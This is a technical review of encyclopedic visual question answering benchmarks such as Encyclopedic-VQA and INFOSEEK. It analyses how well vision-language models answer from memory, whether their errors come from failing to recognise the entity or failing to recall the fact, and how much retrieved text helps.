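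Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, partly because they are averaged differently. Suppose a model trained on Encyclopedic-VQA answers 33% of questions correctly when the entity appeared in training and 15% when it did not. If 17% of the questions concern new entities, its overall score is 30%. INFOSEEK combines its splits with a harmonic mean, which would be 20.6% for the same two figures. Low accuracy on new entities therefore reduces an INFOSEEK score much more.

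The marking rules also differ, and neither benchmark is consistently more lenient. BEM can accept a full sentence or unusual wording that INFOSEEK would reject, so a model that gives wordy but accurate answers would tend to do better on Encyclopedic-VQA. Unlike INFOSEEK, Encyclopedic-VQA has no explicit tolerance for dates, so the mark for a date that is one year out depends on BEM's training examples. A model that gives short, nearly correct numbers would therefore tend to do better on INFOSEEK.

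On Encyclopedic-VQA, a retrieval system has to find the right article among 20 times as many candidates as on INFOSEEK. Encyclopedic-VQA's answers come from the articles the system is supposed to find, whereas many INFOSEEK answers came from Wikidata. Ma and colleagues attribute most of INFOSEEK's unsupported answers to that mismatch. As a result, a system can find the right INFOSEEK article, read it correctly and still be marked wrong.

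The two knowledge bases are now less separate than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues did not release INFOSEEK's knowledge base, so *EchoSight* (2024), a paper about a retrieval system, made a substitute by selecting 100,000 articles from Encyclopedic-VQA's. *Region-R1* (2026) follows earlier work in using a set of the same size, which includes all 6,741 entities covered by INFOSEEK's training and validation questions. An INFOSEEK retrieval score from one of these later papers may therefore be based on searching different articles than the original paper used.

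## How well do models answer from memory alone?

None of the models that Mensink et al. and Chen et al. tested in 2023 could correctly answer a quarter of either benchmark's questions from memory. Small open models from 2025 do about as well. Some of the correct answers were guesses, so these scores overstate what the models know.

### What a model can guess without the photograph

Mensink and colleagues tested GPT-3, PaLM and PaLI on 3,750 Encyclopedic-VQA test questions with no retrieved text. Only PaLI could take images, so GPT-3 and PaLM got the question alone.

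| Model | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI | Photograph and question | 13.0% |
| GPT-3 | Question only | 15.5% |
| PaLM | Question only | 19.7% |

PaLI did worse than two language models that were given no photographs, even though it was given the photographs and had also been trained on OK-VQA, where it scored 64.5%.

A question-only baseline tests the model without the image. The model has to rely on clues in the wording or on what the answer usually is, and its chance of being right depends on how many answers are plausible. One test question asks in which direction a mountain lies from the German-Czech border. PaLI correctly answered "north", but a random guess among the four main compass points would be right about a quarter of the time. PaLI answered "window" to a question about a church that got electricity in 1914. When asked in which month of 1944 a church was destroyed, it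 answered "December", but the correct answer was May.

PaLM's result means that a score of about 20% on Encyclopedic-VQA does not prove that a model recognised anything. Subtracting 19.7 from another model's score would not show how much of that score came from knowledge, because models differ in how well they guess. PaLI must have guessed worse than PaLM, or it would have scored at least as high. It is cleaner to compare the same model's scores with and without the photograph.

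Mensink and colleagues also tried PromptCap, a system that gives a language model a description of the photograph and 32 similar training examples with their answers. This raised PaLM to 29.7% and GPT-3 to 25.6%, a gain of about ten points each. The description may have helped by telling the model something about the picture, and the examples may have helped because about half of the test answers also occur in the training set. Because the system looks up examples during the test, these scores don't measure memory alone.

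INFOSEEK's answers are much harder to guess than Encyclopedic-VQA's. Chen and colleagues showed PaLM five worked examples, then gave it the questions without the photographs. It answered 4.3% correctly in the automatic part and 5.6% in the human part. The comparison between the benchmarks is rough because Mensink and colleagues used a later model, PaLM 2. INFOSEEK's short templates also reveal less about the answer than Encyclopedic-VQA's detailed questions, and exact matching rejects right answers that are worded unexpectedly. Always giving the most common training answer to similarly worded questions scored 3.2% on the automatic part but only 0.3% on the human part, where the questions don't follow the templates.

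### INFOSEEK before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested models with and without fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular set of examples, in this case from INFOSEEK's automatic part. Researchers call testing without fine-tuning "zero-shot" testing.

| Model | Parameters | Automatic part, frozen | Automatic part, fine-tuned | Human part, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
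| BLIP2 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 12 billion | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| PaLI-17B | 17 billion | Close to 0 | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| PaLI-X | 55 billion | Close to 0 | 22.1% | 10.8% |

The same four models scored between 54.7% and 66.1% on OK-VQA. On INFOSEEK's human part, the best scored only about five points higher than PaLM, which answered without the photographs.

The frozen InstructBLIP scored lower than BLIP2 on INFOSEEK. This is odd because InstructBLIP is BLIP2 with further training on 26 image-and-text datasets, and its developers had reported that this training improved results on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues examined the errors and found that InstructBLIP tended to give vague answers. Besides answering "architect" for Thomas Telford, it answered "lake" when asked which body of water a mountain stands beside, while BLIP2 correctly answered "Lake Como".

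The researchers suspect that the extra training caused this, because it included datasets such as VQAv2 and OK-VQA, where the answers are usually general. The fine-tuned scores support this explanation. After a little fine-tuning on INFOSEEK, InstructBLIP almost caught up with BLIP2, which would be surprising if it had lost the facts. Its low score without fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of the facts it had stored.

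### Dates, quantities and other text

The overall scores hide large differences between types of question. These are the results on validation questions about entities that also appear in the training set, but with different questions:

| Model | Dates | Quantities | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| PaLM, question only | 0% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned | 6.9% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
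| InstructBLIP, fine-tuned | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| PaLI-17B, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 18.4% | 27.4% |
| PaLI-X, fine-tuned | 7.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% |

On entities absent from the training set, PaLI-17B answered 1.0% of date questions correctly and PaLI-X 8.1%, although INFOSEEK accepts an error of one year.

Guessing may largely explain why questions about quantities look easier. PaLM answered 11.4% of them correctly without seeing the images, about twice BLIP2's score with the images. A question about the weight of "this bird" in grams already narrows the range of plausible answers, and any answer within 10% counts as correct. The PaLI models beat PaLM by only five to seven percentage points.

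The photograph makes the biggest difference to the remaining answers, where PaLI-X scored 30.0% and PaLM 4.0%. These answers include the names of people, the country an animal comes from and the maker of a car. Chen and colleagues don't score names of people separately, so the 30.0% doesn't show how often PaLI-X can name a building's architect.

### Does fine-tuning draw out knowledge or teach guessing?

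Chen and colleagues conclude that PaLI-X already held a lot of knowledge and needed only a small amount of fine-tuning to use it. The training set leaves out the facts needed to answer the test questions, so they reason that PaLI-X must have learned many of those facts before fine-tuning raised its score from near zero to 22.1%. Another explanation is that fine-tuning taught PaLI-X what an INFOSEEK answer looks like and which answers are common.

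The researchers' claim could still be true if the models learned the form of an answer during fine-tuning. Both PaLI models contain language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so their near-zero scores before fine-tuning probably reflect a failure to answer in the expected way rather than complete ignorance. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from learning which answers are likely.

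"A small amount" of training is a fair description for BLIP2 and arguably for PaLI-X, but not for PaLI-17B. BLIP2 trained for 400 steps of 16 examples, or 6,400 in all, which is less than 1% of the training set. PaLI-X trained on about 102,000 examples, or 11% of the set. PaLI-17B trained for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million in all, which is more than one full pass through the set.

BLIP2 provides the clearest evidence that models knew the facts before fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning changed only the Q-Former, a network that turns the image into input for the language model, so any encyclopedic fact the language model supplied must predate the fine-tuning. But BLIP2 gained only 2.6 points, and the Q-Former could have learned to steer the language model towards common answers.

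The most-common-answer method scores only 3.2%, so the wording of the questions cannot explain PaLI-X's result. However, that method ignores the photograph. A model that sees the photograph can learn to guess better, for example by answering "Armenia" whenever a question about a country comes with a photograph showing a certain style of stonework.

BLIP2's rise from 2 to 10 correct answers on the 11 photographs of Amberd fits both explanations, because the training set included other Armenian places. The photographs also share one answer, so they are closer to one example than to eleven. A question about something Amberd doesn't share with its neighbours, such as its construction date, would be a better test.

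The human part of INFOSEEK is a broader test, because a model can't rely on familiar templates there. PaLI-X's score roughly halves, from 22.1% to 10.8%. Part of the drop comes from the greater share of dates and quantities. Applying the human part's mix of questions to PaLI-X's results by type gives a rough estimate of how large that part is:

0.268 × 7.7 + 0.264 × 16.1 + 0.468 × 30.0 ≈ 20.4

On the validation questions in the table above, PaLI-X scored 25.8% overall, so the change of mix alone would lower its score by about five points. On the matching split of the human part, it scored 12.9%, a further drop of more than seven points. Chen and colleagues suggest that people ask about finer details, which are rare and hard to memorise. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if PaLI-X had learned which answers go with the templates and could not use that knowledge on the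 human part.

The best support for the researchers' claim comes from a small experiment with 30 photographs they took themselves, so no model could have seen them in training. The subjects, which included artworks and fashion products, were also absent from INFOSEEK's training set. PaLI-17B answered 22.2% of the 90 questions correctly and PaLI-X answered 38.9%. Both correctly dated one painting to 1884. Training on INFOSEEK's animals and landmarks is unlikely to teach a model the dates of paintings, so PaLI probably learned this date in earlier training. These percentages are not comparable with the benchmark scores because the researchers chose the subjects and, with only 90 questions, the margin of error for PaLI-X is about ten points either way.

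A fine-tuned model's score probably reflects both facts the model already held and guesses it learned to make during fine-tuning, so it should not be used in place of a frozen model's score.

### Why memory did well on obscure entities

Chen and colleagues grouped INFOSEEK's entities by the average monthly views of their Wikipedia pages in 2022, then compared their two retrieval pipelines with the fine-tuned PaLI-17B, which had no knowledge base. PaLI-17B did much better on the least-viewed entities, especially on questions about geography, while the pipelines did much better on the most-viewed ones. One would expect the pipelines to have the advantage on obscure entities, because models usually remember least about them.

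Their explanation is that a pipeline has to name the entity before it can answer. If it mistakes an obscure chapel for another, it answers about the wrong chapel. PaLI-17B can skip that step and work out the country from the landscape or the architecture. It also did better than the pipeline that reads articles on other coarse questions, such as which continent a building is on.

The comparison is between systems within each group of entities, so it does not mean that PaLI-17B remembered more about obscure places than famous ones. Fine-tuning had also given it a lot of practice at matching scenes to countries. Scenery can suggest a country, but not the year the chapel was built.

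### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on retrieval systems usually compare them with a few models that don't use retrieval. Three papers from 2026 include tables with such comparisons: *UniHEAR*, *Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) and *MaS-VQA* (Mao, Ye and colleagues). Each cell below gives the score on Encyclopedic-VQA's single-hop questions, followed by the score on INFOSEEK's validation set.

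| Model | *UniHEAR* | Chen, Wu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.0%, 18.7% | 21.7%, 23.7% | 16.3%, 16.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1%, 18.9% | – | 19.5%, 18.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | – | – | 15.7%, 12.5% |
| GPT-4V | – | 26.9%, 14.6% | 26.9%, 14.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (text only) | 16.5%, 0.0% | – | – |

Papers report INFOSEEK scores from 16.3% to 23.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Differences in prompts and in how the model generates text are more likely causes than different ways of averaging the two splits. Mao and colleagues, for example, used a setting that makes the output partly random. Averaging explains very little of the range. Chen, Wu and colleagues report 22.8% on unseen questions and 24.1% on unseen entities, and the harmonic mean of those is 23.4%, only slightly below their overall figure. A difference of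 a few points between models in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one answers better from memory.

Frozen models around the size of Qwen3-VL-8B have improved only modestly since 2023. On INFOSEEK, BLIP2 scored 11.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B now scores almost 19%. PaLI-X, which was fine-tuned on INFOSEEK and has about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B, scored higher, at 24.0% on the validation set. On Encyclopedic-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 20%, compared with 13.0% for PaLI.

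Guessing still makes the Encyclopedic-VQA scores hard to interpret. LLaMA-3.1-8B cannot take images, yet it comes within five points of Qwen3-VL-8B and ahead of InternVL3-8B, both of which can. On INFOSEEK, it correctly answered 2.1% of the unseen questions and none of the questions about unseen entities, so the harmonic mean of its two scores is zero. In 2023, PaLM scored 4.8% on the same set when given only the questions and five worked examples. LLaMA may therefore have lost some marks for the form of its answers.

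Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSeeker*, come closer to the same-model comparison that these tables lack. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrieved text that never included the right section, and it scored 22.75% with the photograph and 19.44% without it. This is not a pure test of memory, because the irrelevant text could have distracted the model in both conditions. But it suggests that most of the model's correct answers did not require seeing the picture.

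GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, has the highest Encyclopedic-VQA score in the table and one of the lower INFOSEEK scores. Its knowledge may be less uneven than these scores suggest, because INFOSEEK's exact matching is more likely than Encyclopedic-VQA's BEM to mark a correct full-sentence answer wrong. The two papers report identical GPT-4V figures, probably because both took them from earlier work.

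GPT-4V is also the only proprietary model in these tables, and the others have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the scores don't indicate how much the frontier models of late 2026 can recall.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested how often a model can answer from memory the questions it can answer by searching. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a search agent, which decides whether to look something up. They then took questions that the agent had answered correctly after finding the right article and gave them to the original model without the retrieved text. It answered 32.8% correctly on Encyclopedic-VQA and 35.1% on INFOSEEK, so about two-thirds of the answers depended on the text. These scores are higher than the original model's overall scores, as expected for questions the agent had already got right.

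Before that training, the model was bad at predicting when its memory would be enough. With search tools available, it answered 64.8% of questions without searching, and about 24% of all its answers were correct. After training, it answered 5.4% of questions without searching, and 69.7% of those answers were correct.

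## Do models fail to recognise the entity or to recall the fact?

The simplest way to find out is to tell the model which entity the photograph shows. If recognition is the only obstacle, the model should then answer correctly. Mensink and colleagues tried this by adding the entity's name to each of the 3,750 Encyclopedic-VQA questions they had used to test memory.

| Model | Sees the photograph | Without the name | With the name |
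|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI | Yes | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3 | No | 15.5% | 26.9% |
| PaLM | No | 19.7% | 31.0% |

The name did all the work of recognition for GPT-3 and PaLM. It helped each by about 11 points, but PaLM still got 69% of the questions wrong. The net gain amounts to about one in seven of the questions that PaLM had previously missed:

(31.0 − 19.7) / (100 − 19.7) ≈ 14%

PaLI gained only 3.7 points. It had the photographs as input, so it may already have recognised some of the entities. But even when given the name of every entity, it answered only one question in six. It may also have made poor use of the added text, as it did when it answered "steeple" even though the right passage was in its input. For these models, recalling the fact was a larger part of the difficulty than identifying the entity. Mensink and colleagues likewise conclude that identification is only part of what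 makes the benchmark difficult.

### Reasoning models on ViQuAE

Min and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2026. They tested four open VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The questions were the 1,257 in ViQuAE's test set, which come from written trivia. For each wrong answer, another model, GPT-6 Luna, read the reasoning and judged whether the VLM had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average, it found this mistake in 76.3% of the errors. When the researchers asked those questions again with the entity's name in place of the picture, the VLMs answered 84.9% correctly.

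Multiplying the two averages suggests that giving the model the entity's name would fix about 65% of all errors on ViQuAE, compared with 14% for PaLM and 4% for PaLI on Encyclopedic-VQA. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in at least three ways.

ViQuAE uses trivia questions, so its entities, such as prime ministers and well-known paintings, are more famous than the thousands of species and many minor churches in Encyclopedic-VQA. The facts are easier too. Someone who knows of a prime minister may well know where he was born, but few people who know of a church could say what was installed in it in 1914. The models of 2026 are also stronger than PaLI and can reason before answering. The experiments used different models and different questions, so they cannot show how much each difference contributes.

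The wording of ViQuAE's questions often reveals the entity, which also affects the comparison. On the same 1,257 pictures, Qwen3.5-9B named the entity correctly 41.6% of the time but answered the knowledge question correctly 55.9% of the time, so it must have answered some questions without being able to name the entity. Clues in the wording probably also made the facts easier to recall once the researchers supplied the name. For questions with few clues, such as "Who founded this monastery?", supplying the name would probably correct less than 84.9% of errors.

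### What helps a model recognise an entity

Min and colleagues also investigated why a model's reasoning sometimes leads to the wrong entity. In one example, a model is given a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes, describes them as scholars in discussion and names the wrong painting. In a better attempt, it identifies two keys beside the seated man, the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, and correctly answers that the painting shows Saints Peter and Paul. The researchers call a detail such as the keys an entity-recall clue.

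The researchers tested whether these clues matter by inserting text into the models' reasoning. They used a simpler task, naming the entity in pictures from ViQuAE and from PopVQA, a collection of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. GPT-6.1 Sol proposed clues for each picture, and the researchers discarded any that were not visible, gave away the answer, or did not let GPT-6 Luna identify the entity from the clue alone.

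They then selected questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. The model evidently knew these entities, so ignorance did not explain its failures. For each question, the researchers took a failed attempt and found the first wrong name in the reasoning. At that point they inserted either a clue, a general description of the picture, or nothing, and had the model continue eight times.

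| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-recall clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy compared with inserting nothing. A longer description of the picture barely helped, while a clue giving one telling detail often did, even after the model had proposed a wrong name. However, the clue both reported something the model might not have seen and picked out the detail that mattered, so either could explain the improvement. The results also apply only to entities that a model can sometimes recognise, and do not show that a clue would help with, for example, a moth the model has never learned to name.

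The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to look for clues, using a method they call ClueRL. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers each question several times, here eight, and learns from the differences between its attempts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each attempt's "advantage" then determines whether training makes its words more or less likely:

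advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. ClueRL calculates a separate advantage for stating a clue and adds it only to the words that do so. An attempt that notices the keys but names the wrong painting can therefore earn credit for the clue while losing it for the answer. Limiting the clue advantage to those words seems to matter. When the researchers spread it over the whole attempt, Qwen3.5-4B reached 43.1% on held-out questions, compared with 44.4% for ordinary GRPO and 47.9% for ClueRL.

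On three test sets of entities absent from training, ClueRL raised the average share of entities named correctly from 32.6% to 34.5% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 37.7% for the larger. Ordinary GRPO accounted for 1.2 points of each gain. Accuracy on knowledge questions also rose, by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training contained no such questions. This is good evidence that better recognition leads to better answers, but the gains are small. Most entities remained unrecognised, and in one of the test sets, WorldVQA, only 30.4% of the questions had a picture with a usable clue. The WorldVQA paper reports that models have more trouble recognising rarer entities, and attributes this to a lack of knowledge rather than unclear pictures. Rarity is likely to be a common problem in Encyclopedic-VQA because it covers thousands of species.

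Some failures to name an entity are failures of recall. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) reports that models often have knowledge of an entity that they can use to choose among candidates but cannot produce when asked an open question. The count of recognition failures therefore depends on the test. A model that can confirm the name "pale tussock moth" but not produce it could pass the yes/no check that Vo and colleagues used, yet count as a failure for Min and colleagues, who judged the entity that the model settled on by itself.

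### Benchmarks that score the two steps separately

INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA give one mark for the whole answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, instead wrote each of their 500 questions in two versions. One question shows a street scene with a large billboard and asks in which year the brand on the billboard announced its commitment to precious metals. The text-only version asks the same thing about Piaget, the Swiss watchmaker, and the answer to both is 1957. The researchers tested 15 models on both versions and calculated the relative drop:

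relative drop = (text-only score − score with the image) / text-only score

| Model | Text only | With the image | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 67.6% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4% | 61.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% | 64.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4% | 51.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.6% | 38.4% | 21.0% |

GPT-4o failed 22.4% of the questions even when the text contained everything it needed from the image, and having to use the image lowered its score by another ten points. Missing facts were therefore a bigger problem than the image, as they were for the other four models in the table. On a subset of 129 harder questions, having to use the image lowered GPT-4o's score further, from 56.6% to 37.2%, as expected, since the researchers had chosen that subset partly for its difficult images.

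The relative drop can make a weak model's vision look worse than it is. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both lost about ten points, but the loss is a larger fraction of Qwen's lower text-only score. Wang and colleagues use the relative drop to judge a model's visual component. This assumes that the whole drop comes from failing to recognise what the image shows, but it could also come from models recognising the brand and failing to connect it with what they know.

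Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChineseSimpleVQA*, tested recognition directly. They paired each of their 1,100 images with two questions in Chinese. One asks what the image shows, such as a chestnut, and the other asks for a fact about it, such as its plant family. OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the 35 models, scoring 79.1% on recognition and 68.8% on the facts.

The researchers then checked whether each model had recognised the object in factual questions that several models had got wrong. Misrecognition accounted for less than half of the errors made by o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Max, and more than half for the other models they examined. Stronger models therefore do not necessarily fail mainly at recognition, although the ViQuAE results alone might suggest that they do. A better model can improve at recognition or recall, and the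 balance of its errors also depends on how obscure the facts are. The researchers had also removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, which probably affected this balance.

A model can misrecognise an entity and still answer correctly. DeepSeek-VL2 scored 32.0% on recognition but 33.4% on the facts. Gu and colleagues explain this with a spider, *Misumena vatia*. A model that identifies it only as a crab spider (family Thomisidae) can still correctly place it in the order Araneae. Their error analysis also counts a failure as misrecognition when a model does not recognise a chestnut and would not know its family even if given the name, although a better view of the object would not have helped. The way to find these cases is to supply the name, as Min and colleagues did.

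### Recognising the entity but not reaching the fact

A model can recognise an entity and know the fact, yet still answer wrongly, as with the "unrecallable facts" of Vo and colleagues. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA to measure how much accuracy models lose this way. They showed each model pictures from a set of 15,395 and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked each question twice, once naming the entity, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and once calling it "the subject of this image".

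| Model | Entities recognised | Correct with the name | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost 18 points on entities it had just named. When asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, models often gave the name of the person in the picture, which suggests that they had identified the person but failed to recall the relative. Pictures occasionally helped, however. A French national team shirt, for instance, indicates an athlete's language.

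Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, used a stricter filter, keeping a question only if the model could identify the entity and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from an uninformative picture, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families averaged 84.7% with the name alone and 42.1% with the picture alone.

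This gap is much wider than the one on PopVQA, partly because the filter removed every fact the model could not state when it had the name, so a high score with the name alone was almost guaranteed. The widest gap was on one of the four test sets that used handwritten digits and simple sums instead of encyclopedic facts. The result is best understood as a high failure rate for facts that tests show a model knows about things they show it recognises.

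### Does recognition come too late in the network?

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. Developers often build a VLM by attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model, known as its backbone. The researchers compared 14 VLMs answering from a picture with their backbones answering from the entity's name. For models trained on images from the start, which have no separate backbone, they compared the same model's answers from the two kinds of input.

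The researchers took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write the questions. For each VLM, they discarded the pictures whose entity it could not name. They checked the discards for one model, Pixtral-12B, which had failed on about 24% of the pictures. Most of its mistakes were near misses, such as naming the ocean liner *Mauretania* instead of the *Monterey*. Each VLM then answered 1,000 questions about entities it had named correctly.

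| Model | With the name | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the image, though four of them lost only two to four points, a small difference for 1,000 questions. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points. Pixtral-Large also did worse, despite its size. Models trained on images from the start lost little or nothing, as did the two Qwen models, which had received far more image training than LLaVA.

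The proposed explanation depends on the order of a language model's computations. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token separately. When the input contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early MLP sublayers add related facts, including that the glacier is in Argentina. A photograph of the glacier enters the model as image tokens that are very unlike these words. If the model identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, the early MLP sublayers have already run without the name.

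Venhoff and colleagues tested this on three LLaVA models with large losses, and on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had small losses or none. They began with attribution patching, which estimates how much each sublayer contributes to an answer. For each VLM and each backbone, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and followed these steps:

1. Run the model normally and store the output of every sublayer.
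2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens that identify the entity. These are the words of the name for a backbone and the image tokens for a VLM.
3. Measure how far the noise has shifted the model's probabilities for the next token.
4. For each sublayer, multiply the change in its output by the gradient, which is how strongly the shift responds to that output. A large product means that the sublayer matters for the answer.

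In the backbones, the early layers mattered at the tokens of the name, and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the last token of the input, where the answer begins. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern with images. In the LLaVA models, only the middle-to-late layers mattered, which is consistent with images bypassing the step in the early layers.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers next changed the computation directly. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly and the VLM had not. They ran the backbone on the entity's name, copied the outputs of its early MLP sublayers into the VLM, and let the VLM finish its answer. An image has no tokens matching the words of a name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the copied outputs would push the VLM most strongly towards the backbone's answer.

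This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied to random positions. The 35% is probably inflated, because the method chose the position using the backbone's answer, which was correct for all of these questions, and because the researchers reported the best of several ranges of layers. The 19-point advantage over random positions is still evidence that the LLaVA models were missing something the early sublayers normally provide.

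Another comparison supports the explanation less well. In "back-patching", the researchers copied the VLM's own image representations from later layers into earlier ones, so that the earlier layers could use an entity the model had already identified. If timing were the only problem, this should have helped a lot, but it corrected only 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than copying to random positions. Perhaps format matters as well as timing, because early layers cannot use representations in the form that later layers produce.

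Finally, the researchers used probes to find out at which layer the entity's identity becomes available. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to tell which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The researchers trained one at every layer, using activity at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well throughout. The 50 kinds came from ImageNet, a general set of labelled photographs, so the probes tested recognition of broad categories rather than specific entities, such as a particular glacier.

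### Early recognition did not close the gap

Cohen and colleagues had already found signs of late processing, but one of their results complicates the explanation. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a picture of one entity and, at a chosen layer, replaced the image tokens with those from a picture of another. When they did this before about layer 14 of 32, the model always named the replacement. For example, after 13 layers of processing a picture of LeBron James, it would still answer "Spotify" if given the image tokens for Spotify's logo. It usually named the original only when the replacement happened at about layer 20 or later. The question's tokens therefore seem to take the entity's identity from the image mainly in the middle layers.

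In another experiment, they froze the image tokens at an early stage, so that later layers could read them but not process them further. Two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B could still name many entities when the tokens were frozen from the start, and one of them could name almost half. For these entities, the image encoder had already supplied enough information to name them.

The gap between name and image was no smaller for entities that models recognised early, though it should have been if late recognition caused the loss of facts. In one version, the gap was 18.2 points for these entities and 15.4 for the rest. In the other, it was 18.3 and 17.0. The researchers suggest that the identity is present in the image tokens but still reaches the question's tokens too late. This is compatible with the probing results, because Venhoff and colleagues measured activity at the question's tokens, not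 the image's. For at least some entities, the delay may therefore lie in passing the identity on rather than recognising it.

### Writing the name down first

If the backbone needs the entity's name as text, the VLM could write the name itself. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Their prompt told the VLM to describe the image, identify the entity, summarise what it knew and then answer. Once the name is in the text, the early layers can process it like any other name.

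Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its backbone reached when it also reasoned from the name. GPT-4o rose from 73% to 79%, which closed its gap. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed more than half of its gap, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, partly because its replies became less orderly. Some of the gains came from reasoning in general, since answers from the name also improved by one to seven points. Most VLMs gained more than that, which supports the idea that writing the name helped.

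This may also help explain why Min and colleagues found so many recognition errors in 2026. Their models normally reason in writing, so once they have identified an entity, they can usually write its name and use it to recall the fact. The remaining errors come from writing down the wrong name, which reasoning cannot easily correct. Neither experiment tests this link directly.

Newer models still do much worse with images than with names. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of about 8 to 28 points on encyclopedic questions about cultural topics, with the largest for GPT-5.2. These figures include entities that the models failed to recognise, so they don't show how often a model recognised an entity but failed to recall the fact. Recognition also seems to improve more slowly than knowledge as models grow. Going from the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter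 version of Qwen3-VL added 21 points on describing a topic from its name, but fewer than two on recognising the topic in an image.

The right remedy depends on which step failed. Better reasoning can help a model that almost recognises a painting, and writing the name down can help one that recognises a glacier but cannot say where it is. Neither will supply a fact the model never learned. Vo and colleagues found failures both before and after recognition in all four of their models, on PopVQA and on the species questions from Encyclopedic-VQA. They trained probes to predict the kind of failure before the model answered, then matched the help to the prediction, for example by repairing the image, helping the model identify the entity or providing a passage containing the fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain presumably came from the help itself, but the result shows that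 a model's internal activity can help predict where its answer will go wrong.

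## How much does the right page help?

PaLM answered 69% of Encyclopedic-VQA's questions incorrectly even when told which entity the photograph showed, so Mensink and colleagues also gave it text containing the answer. In one oracle condition, the model received the whole Wikipedia article on the entity, and in another, only the section marked as the source of the answer. They then replaced the oracle with a real search using Google Lens, an image search engine that indexes billions of web images.

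| Text supplied | PaLI | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct article | 29.7% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Correct section | 48.8% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Article found with Lens | 21.4% | 48.0% | 44.9% |
| Section found with Lens | 28.1% | 48.8% | 44.6% |

### Reading from the correct page

PaLM scored 87.0% when given the correct section, which may be close to the highest score possible on the benchmark. The majority answers of human experts matched the reference answers on only 86% of sampled questions, so some of PaLM's remaining errors may come from the answer key or the marking.

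Finding the answer in the right section is fairly easy, partly because most questions started as statements in that section, so their wording often resembles the sentence that answers them. The sections are also short, averaging 868 tokens in the audit by Ma and colleagues.

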